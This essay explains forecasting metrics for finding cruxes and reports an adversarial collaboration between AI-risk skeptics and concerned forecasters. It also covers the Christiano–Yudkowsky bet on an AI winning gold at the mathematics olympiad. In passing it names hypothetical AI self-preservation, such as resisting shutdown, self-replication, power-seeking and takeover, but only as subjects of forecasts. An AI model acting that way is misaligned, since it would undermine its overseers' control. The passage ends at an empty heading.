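To compare two people, FRI first needs a measure of how much they disagree. It adds what A would gain by adopting B's credence, if B were right, to what B would gain by adopting A's, if A were right. For credences a and b, this simplifies to the difference in probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

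The next step is to average the future disagreement over the two answers, but A and B give the event different probabilities. FRI uses a compromise, w, whose odds are the geometric mean of theirs. A's odds on the event are 3:7 and B's are 1:9, so w is 17.9 percent. Value of discrimination (VOD) is then:

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

For A and B, D is now 0.477. It would rise to 0.700 if the event happened and fall to 0.331 if it did not, for a weighted average of 0.397. The VOD is therefore 0.080, or 16.7 percent of the present disagreement. FRI calls a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux, meaning that its answer should on average increase the disagreement.

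Even a convergent crux can widen the gap if it resolves one way. If the event happens, A's probability of catastrophe rises by 15 points and B's by only 0.4, so the gap grows from 19.9 to 34.5 points. Yet B treats the evidence as stronger than A does. B's odds of catastrophe grow fivefold and A's only about twofold, so the ratio between their odds falls from 250 to 107. Whether they have moved closer therefore depends on the scale, and onlookers who compare percentages will think the event has polarized them.

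VOD doesn't measure who is right, so agreement on a false conclusion counts as much as agreement on a true one. It can also be close to zero for a question that would teach both people a great deal, if the answer would shift their views in the same direction by similar amounts. And it is calculated using a probability for C that neither person holds, which hides how differently they expect the dispute to go.

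Both scores assume that A and B have the same event in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that A and B may not, even when the wording is identical. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures a harmless malfunction that technically counts. Part of the gap between their conditional forecasts would then come from picturing different events.

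### Why one question seldom closes a large gap

A expects the gap to average 19.8 points after the answer (0.3 × 34.5 + 0.7 × 13.5), almost the same as today. B expects it to average 15.6. They differ because each expects their own credence to stay the same on average and only the other person's to move. A expects B's credence to rise from 0.1 to about 0.19 percent, while B expects A's to fall from 20 to 15.7 percent.

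In general, the average shift that A expects in B's credence is:

(A's P(C) − B's P(C)) × (B's P(U | C) − B's P(U | not C))

Swapping the letters gives the shift that B expects in A's credence. If both gave the event the same probability, the first factor would be zero, and neither would expect the other to move on average. If A also stayed above B whatever the answer, the expected gap would equal today's gap, however much either of them would learn. So when alignment theorists agree about the next few years but disagree about what follows, the answers to their near-term questions may be very informative and still not tend to bring them together.

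A question would close the whole gap only if A and B agreed on how likely catastrophe would be given each answer. Their disagreement about catastrophe would then come entirely from their disagreement about the event, so a gap of 19.9 points would require them to differ by at least 19.9 points on how likely the event is.

Rosenberg and colleagues construct a nearly perfect crux of this kind. Alice gives extinction a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent, but both would move to 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and to below 1 percent if it did not. The question reaches 99.3 percent of the maximum VOD. This requires Alice to give such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob to give it 44 percent. Two people who disagree that much about the next few years would probably already know it without calculating VOD.

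Each person's own credence also limits the chance they can give to changing their mind by a given amount. B can give at most a 0.5 percent chance to any event that would raise B's credence to A's 20 percent. A can give at most about an 80 percent chance to learning something that would lower A's credence to B's 0.1 percent. To reach that 80 percent, A would have to become certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases, and hardly any question about the next few years could be that decisive.

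When the two sides expect different changes in belief, they may have grounds for a bet. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated each group's VOI using the other group's probability for the event, which shows how much each group expects the other to learn. In the invented example, A expects B to learn about 2.5 times as much as B expects to, so A could offer to bet that B will be surprised.

### Several questions at once

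Several questions might together close most of a gap that one question closes only partly, but their scores do not simply add up. Suppose A and B consider five events, each with the same probabilities as C, and the events are independent of one another given whether a catastrophe is coming. If none of the five happens, A falls to 2.4 percent and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. B gives this outcome a 59 percent chance and A gives it 20 percent. If exactly two of the five happen, the gap becomes 21.9 points, slightly wider than it is today.

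If all five events happen, A ends up at 92 percent and B at 76. The gap between them first grows, reaching 60 points after the third event, and then starts to close. But A gives all five events about a 0.9 percent chance, and B about one in 24,000, so the two are more likely to reach agreement through a long period in which nothing alarming happens.

Two independent questions of this kind would provide 10.9 percent of A's maximum VOI, nearly double the 5.6 percent from one. Assuming independence is generous, since the same progress in AI may lead to several milestones at once. If the two questions always had the same answer, the second would add nothing. Questions can also be worth more together than separately. For example, a very capable AI may worry someone only if developers cannot control it, so learning just one of those facts would not be very informative. McCaslin and colleagues suspect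 that most of the very best questions combine conditions in this way.

Individual scores cannot distinguish these cases, so forecasters have to consider combinations. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so their results cannot show how far several surprises together would change people's forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues did ask, using four yes-or-no questions that superforecasters had rated highly. The questions were whether AI systems would lock people out of services, whether extinction-level pathogens would become cheap to make, whether AI would cause over a million deaths without an effective response, and whether developers would shut down a power-seeking system. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers and the probability of extinction under each. The form then showed them the overall risk that their answers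 implied.

On average, they would multiply their credence in extinction by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. One forecaster's credence of 4.2 percent made up most of the group's average of 0.94 percent, so these multiples mostly reflect that person's answers. Each added question also doubles the work, and ten questions would require 1,024 combinations. Two of the seven forecasters had raised their overall credence about fourfold since the earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether these two had changed their minds because of events since that survey or because they had thought through the scenarios.

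## Adversarial collaborations between AI-risk skeptics and the concerned

FRI devised its two scores for a study where AI-risk skeptics and people worried about AI spent eight weeks looking for cruxes together. FRI called the study an adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. In other fields, it has produced useful evidence but changed few participants' minds.

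### Results in other fields

*Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a protocol for adversarial collaboration. Two opponents and a neutral arbiter agree on a first experiment. Each opponent names results that would change their mind, at least to some extent, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter also controls the data, and may publish with only one opponent if the other backs out. Both sides accept in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each may propose another, because people often think of good objections only after seeing a result they dislike. Kahneman and Hertwig used the protocol to study a common error in judging probabilities, with Mellers as arbiter. After several experiments, the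 two opponents still interpreted the results differently.

The Cogitate Consortium applied the method to two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates information, and its proponents expect the relevant activity mainly at the back of the cortex. Both camps agreed on predictions before the research teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

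Workspace theorists predicted a short burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image was visible. The teams found the lasting activity but no lasting synchronization. They could read only some of an image's content from the frontal cortex, and they found hardly any sign of a second burst when the image vanished. Each theory therefore failed a test that its supporters had approved.

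Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed its successful predictions and attributed the missing synchronization to the limits of the recordings. Workspace theorists suggested that participants may not have consciously attended to an image's disappearance. In September 2023, a few months after the first results came out, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

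*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains why such tests are rarely decisive. One theory may directly predict an experiment's result while a rival needs auxiliary assumptions to predict anything, so the rival's supporters have little confidence in their prediction. Researchers who insist on an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral.

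Opponents can make more progress when they disagree about the size of an effect. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, by Bowes, Clark and colleagues, is an example. Some psychologists believe that conservatives are slower than liberals to change their beliefs in response to evidence, some believe this of extremists on both sides, and others expect no difference. Two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans found that conservatives were more rigid than liberals by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and that the link between extremism and rigidity was about as weak. The results didn't fully support any of the three views, but they made claims of a strong effect hard to defend.

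*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gives a rough idea of how often the method changes minds. About 34 percent of people who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported that they hadn't, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some in the last group said they now knew when each side's intuition held.

### From the tournament to the 2023 study

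The AI study grew out of FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar and FRI report that 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and discussed threats to humanity in four stages from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although they had four months and incentives to share their best arguments.

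Critics of the tournament had several explanations: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, discussion had tailed off, and few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. FRI ran the second study in April and May 2023, partly to test these explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

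FRI recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. It found the eleven concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, through a wider search and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

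FRI paid participants by the hour. The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarized the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

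Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into "flash" questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and asked four questions in depth, which took about an hour each. Nobody ran an experiment, so the participants completed only the first half of Kahneman's protocol, in which opponents say what would change their minds. Most of the results will not be known until 2030.

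### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, though their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the skeptics' was 1 percent, so their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places.

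Even the concerned group's five-point fall had little to do with the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and three of the six mentioned the growing response of governments and the public to AI. A fourth re-examined how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived and found the record less bleak than expected. A fifth gave more weight to AI taking over without killing everyone, partly because of discussions in the project, and the sixth gave no reason.

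The skeptics revised their forecasts both up and down. One applied conservation of expected evidence without naming it. This skeptic saw about a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and realized that the current forecast must therefore be too low. They multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again, which still left it at only 0.0001 percent.

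### Whether the two groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups hadn't understood each other, in which case more contact should have brought them together. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups wrote that skeptics consider it hard to kill everyone, expect that many things would have to go wrong first, and distrust theory without examples. Both wrote that the concerned group points to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and competition that makes developers careless.

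A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics, in describing the concerned group's arguments, had left out one participant's claim that *survival* requires many things to go right. They had instead credited the group with a precautionary argument it rarely made, that people should prepare for terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. So the skeptics could repeat most of the individual arguments but missed the assumption that made them seem so strong.

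Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because people can summarize an argument well without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Ngo had also found it difficult to see why Yudkowsky's central intuition was convincing. Three of the eleven concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied with the other group, and some participants thought the other side was still misreading them.

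### Cruxes due by 2030

The groups might instead have disagreed because they expected different things from AI in the next few years. The best convergent crux was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Versions of this question were the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

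In the median pair for this question, the skeptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant put it at 22.9 percent. The skeptic thought such a finding was 15 percent likely and would barely change their estimate in response. The concerned participant thought it was 31.5 percent likely, and would raise their estimate to 30.5 percent if it occurred or lower it to 19.4 percent if it did not. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30.3 percentage points or shrink to about 19.2.

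On FRI's logarithmic measure, learning the answer should reduce this pair's disagreement by 5.35 percent on average. Rosenberg and colleagues convert that to 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by the same compromise probability of 22.2 percent, gives a reduction of only about 1.0 point. With the concerned participant's own probability of 31.5 percent, the average gap is still 22.7 points, so this person should not expect the answer to narrow it.

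The concerned participants did not all agree on whether such a finding would raise or lower their concern. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be relieved that the tests had caught it in time.

The highest-ranked questions for one group had little in common with those for the other. The table lists four for each group, with that group's median answers.

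| Event by 2030 | Chance | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | | | |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| An AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
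| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| **Concerned** | | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| METR or a similar group reports the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
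| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person's beliefs. In the METR row, for example, the concerned group's median forecast after a positive finding is the same as its original 25 percent, even though some members would raise their forecasts and others would lower them.

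Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the concerned group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not move at all. One skeptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, they need not be convincing after changing their minds. This was the most divergent crux in the study, and learning the answer should on average widen the gap between the median pair of skeptic and concerned participant from 30 points to about 33.

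Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took their peers changing their minds as a sign that important evidence had appeared. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it doesn't identify the evidence. If Christiano and the other four are waiting for a particular observation, that observation is the useful crux.

Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. They included American economic growth averaging 4 percent a year, a federal requirement to test AI systems before release, and AI writing review articles that get published and phone apps that reach the top ten. The wording may explain some of these results. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation, but a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of it moved neither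 group's median. One participant complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

Each participant's own best question was more informative, reaching a median of 5.3 percent of that person's maximum value of information among the concerned and 9.5 percent among the skeptics. Even so, most of the disagreement was not about the pre-2030 events the study asked about.

### The next thousand years

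The groups came closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when asked in what year AI would become the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045, the median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never.

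At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked when AI would first cause any of three bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| First bad outcome from AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The totals, 40 and 30 percent, are surprisingly similar. In follow-up interviews and written comments, skeptics said they expected the trouble to come much later because some important tasks would still need humans, as happened with self-driving cars, and because robots would lag behind software. They also said societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The skeptics put the chance of that by 2100 at 20 percent, and the concerned group put it at 4 percent.

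But the similar totals probably overstate the agreement, because the list combines extinction with large falls in well-being. For extinction that an AI causes on purpose by 2100, the median was 12 percent among the concerned and 0.02 percent among the skeptics, a factor of 600. The skeptics were more worried about a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4 percent against 2 percent.

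The groups also disagreed about explosive economic growth, defined as world output in some year by 2070 exceeding its previous peak by more than 15 percent. The concerned group put the probability at 15 to 75 percent, and the skeptics at 0.1 to 11.2 percent. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, but the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk, and forecasting growth can't settle the risk debate until that is resolved. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, because the growth would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would become less worried, some of them because it would show that people were keeping such AI under control. Four would not change their level of worry.

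### Different standards of evidence

The fourth explanation, which has the least direct evidence, is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Skeptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which could fail to happen. One concerned participant called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with their own "default-failure" reasoning, in which it is survival that depends on a long chain of events. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

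Rosenberg and colleagues also observed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while skeptics preferred base rates and demonstrations. They based this on what participants wrote and said, and did not test it on other topics. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody can call this a difference in worldview without knowing whether the concerned group reasons the same way about other questions, because doing so only for AI may be special pleading.

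Another reader suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can just cite the record. A third replied that this does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable. If such an argument fails to raise the estimates of people with excellent forecasting records even to 1 or 2 percent, that counts against the argument. This is a fair challenge to the concerned group, but its force depends on whether those records, mostly earned on questions that resolved within two years, are good evidence of accuracy about 2100.

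### Limits of the study

The groups were small, and FRI chose them for their strong disagreement, so they don't represent skeptics or worried experts as a whole. Open Philanthropy paid for the work, suggested some of the concerned participants, and was to supply the panel that would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. There was no comparison group that read the same news without talking to the other side.

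To see how much the rankings depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the actual answers. The concerned group's top questions mostly kept their ranks. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of their lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent in the ten-minute version but 17 percent in the one-hour version, below the group's unconditional forecast. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. In the quick version, the median skeptic gave a 15 percent chance that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve proposed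 AI policies. In the longer version, the median chance that it would formally adopt at least five of them was 50 percent. A stricter condition should be less likely, so much of that difference must come from the extra thought, the wording or the slightly later deadline.

People were also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to make little difference to their forecasts, but when they did lower their forecasts, the main reason they gave was policy attention. This makes every score in the study less reliable, since all the scores depend on such predictions.

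### The 2030 questions in late 2026

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems from 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. This effectively answers the question, but a panel must still agree that the AI supplied the key pieces.

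The skeptics had given this solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so the result favors the skeptics' forecast by one bit. But by both sides' own account, it was almost useless as a crux in the dispute about risk. The median skeptic had expected to learn nothing from it, and the median concerned forecast of catastrophe was slightly lower if it happened (20 percent) than if it did not (about 24 percent).

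Another question was whether an AI would forecast more accurately in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters on a set of 100 questions. The concerned group gave this a 33 percent chance, and the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters themselves, gave it 19 percent. In 2026 FRI announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing new models with human forecasts from 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best humans slightly ahead and expected parity in about six months.

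Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. With more than three years to go, both groups' forecasts now look too low, the skeptics' 19 percent more so than the concerned group's 33 percent.

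The groups disagreed more sharply about federal testing requirements. The concerned group gave an 80 percent chance that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the skeptics gave a 10 percent chance. Mandatory outside testing was still a proposal in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

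The METR question will take the longest to bring the two groups closer, because most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if there is no positive finding by December 31, 2030. A positive finding could come at any time before then.

### Which side forecast AI better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) offers a larger sample of near-term forecasts, drawn from the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

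The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives figures for three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that models reached, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Each result favors the experts by a factor of between two and three and a half, but the three are not independent, since they all reflect the same progress in language models. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

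These results count against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI improves, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The tournament's experts were not the concerned group in the 2023 study, and the skeptics in that study already expected powerful AI this century. They doubted that it would want to kill everyone, or could do so by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

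The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute started in order to track changes of opinion. In spring 2026 the panel again answered a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. It also forecast when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047, now slightly earlier than the median expert's 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Neither question is about extinction, so the answers cannot show whether superforecasters have moved toward the 5 percent that the skeptics named as their own best crux.

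## The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the mathematics olympiad

A bet gets a prediction out of someone much faster than an eight-week study. It needs only a question with a date and two people who assign different probabilities to the answer. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. But the two men had been arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden, and the medal was weak evidence about that.

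### Gradual or sudden progress

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky was debating Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had. Christiano defended a gradual view in a 2018 essay about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year.

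Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms the economy almost as fast. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would have nearly as much effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 percent of the human impact. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

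The 2018 essay had already answered the chimpanzee example. It argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it gave a reason why AI might not repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but no positive reason to expect a smooth curve.

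Past events did not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because each could fit them to his own view. When they talked again on November 3, 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought the report, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view of current AI. Christiano found neither AlphaGo nor GPT-3 very surprising. He said it was hard to tell who had been surprised by such systems unless people stated some predictions beforehand.

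### The search for a question

Christiano offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky wanted, and promised to move toward Yudkowsky's view if Yudkowsky's predictions turned out as good as his own. A bet was hard to find because Yudkowsky made few confident predictions about the near future. He thought any given trend might continue or break. He expected it to be very hard to find anything that he considered 75 percent likely within five years and Christiano considered only 25 percent likely.

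Christiano suggested pooling several unlikely events. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprises a 20 percent chance, Christiano gives each 5 percent, and the surprises are independent. If none happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.95 / 0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, which favors Christiano by 1.2 bits. If exactly one happens, the result favors Yudkowsky by about one bit. Five such questions would have made a decent test, but they never made a list.

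Yudkowsky did name three events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), and Yudkowsky listed the events again in the discussion there:

- Programmers of a certain skill would earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ends.
- Someone would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

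Christiano did not expect the first, and he thought people would have to face the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet on growth, and in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* he gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, clearly caused by automation. This is a much lower bar than a doubling, since four years of 10 percent growth compound to only 46 percent. The growth question bore most directly on takeoff, but it was nearly useless as a bet because, as Christiano saw, Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was so close that there was no time left for four such years.

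The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, which would have let him make surprising predictions of his own. Christiano reports that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days", so Yudkowsky never had to bet against an event happening.

The olympiad came up when Yudkowsky asked what automated theorem provers should be unable to do within five years. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Researchers had set a "grand challenge" to build an AI that wins gold there. Christiano first thought this was significantly more than five years away, and he soon put the chance of it happening by the end of 2025 below 4 percent. Someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave it about 8 percent.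 Yudkowsky doubled that and said his probability was at least 16 percent.

Christiano then looked through the contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do. He judged gold unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in four, and possible in the other two. He had forgotten how often a contestant could get gold by solving only four problems. He raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent, at least double what it had been days earlier, without any news about AI, and left his estimate for solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. Christiano, who had competed at the olympiad himself, later attributed his first guess to a common tendency to overestimate how hard the problems in one's own field are.

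### The terms and the stakes

The final question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits. Both men dropped the grand challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to state a probability above 16 percent if he had one, because he suspected Yudkowsky would want more credit for a win than a 16 percent prediction would justify. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16 percent.

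They staked no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit", measured in bits:

AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or 0.13 bits for Christiano

Christiano stood to lose nearly eight times as much as he could gain, which was fair given that he thought he would very probably win. By their own probabilities, Christiano expected to gain 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky 0.05. A single bet on an unlikely event gives little evidence about who forecasts better, and Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

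Christiano first wrote that onlookers who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won. A reader thought 1.05 times would be more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano withdrew the advice and agreed that people could reasonably not update much. The reader was right, because the bet tested a few hours of thought about a contest, which depended only partly on each man's general theory of AI.

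Other readers doubted that a gold medal was a good measure of reasoning. One, a former IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that programs can mechanically solve most geometry problems and several kinds of algebra problems. In a year like 2015, the medalist argued, a specialized program might score 35 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Christiano found this plausible, but he expected that in most years such a program would be unable to solve some of the problems.

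### The updates Christiano wrote down

Christiano also stated in advance how a gold medal would change his mind about two larger questions: whether transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would arrive by 2040, and whether there would be a hard, or sudden, takeoff. He gave rough probabilities for each before the result and after a gold, and the other two columns follow from these by Bayes' rule.

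| Claim | Credence in 2022 | If an AI won gold | Likelihood ratio | If none did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

The odds go from 1:3 to 2:3 for the first claim and from 3:7 to 1:1 for the second. The last column uses Christiano's 8 percent chance of gold. His figures imply that he gave gold a 13 percent chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6 percent if it was not. By his estimates, a gold medal would be surprising in either case and would favor a hard takeoff only moderately.

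Christiano explained the second update by saying that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. He added a third update without putting a number on it. If he was wrong to find a gold so surprising, his error bars were probably too narrow in general, and Yudkowsky would be right that the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky had argued that people can seldom rule out an advance more than about two years ahead.

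Christiano also said that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought the result would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, because he believed that both men were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems. He said it would not test the extrapolation of trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend. Nor would it test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields or whether investors invest heavily in economically important ones, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had little economic value.

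He would not update on a silver or bronze medal, because he thought that result much more likely than gold, with perhaps a 20 percent chance. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less.

Yudkowsky posted no matching list of updates in that discussion, so onlookers knew how losing would change Christiano's view of takeoff but not how losing would have changed Yudkowsky's. Lewis's bet with Shulman on the quality of MIRI's research was one-sided in the same way.

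### The results of July 2025

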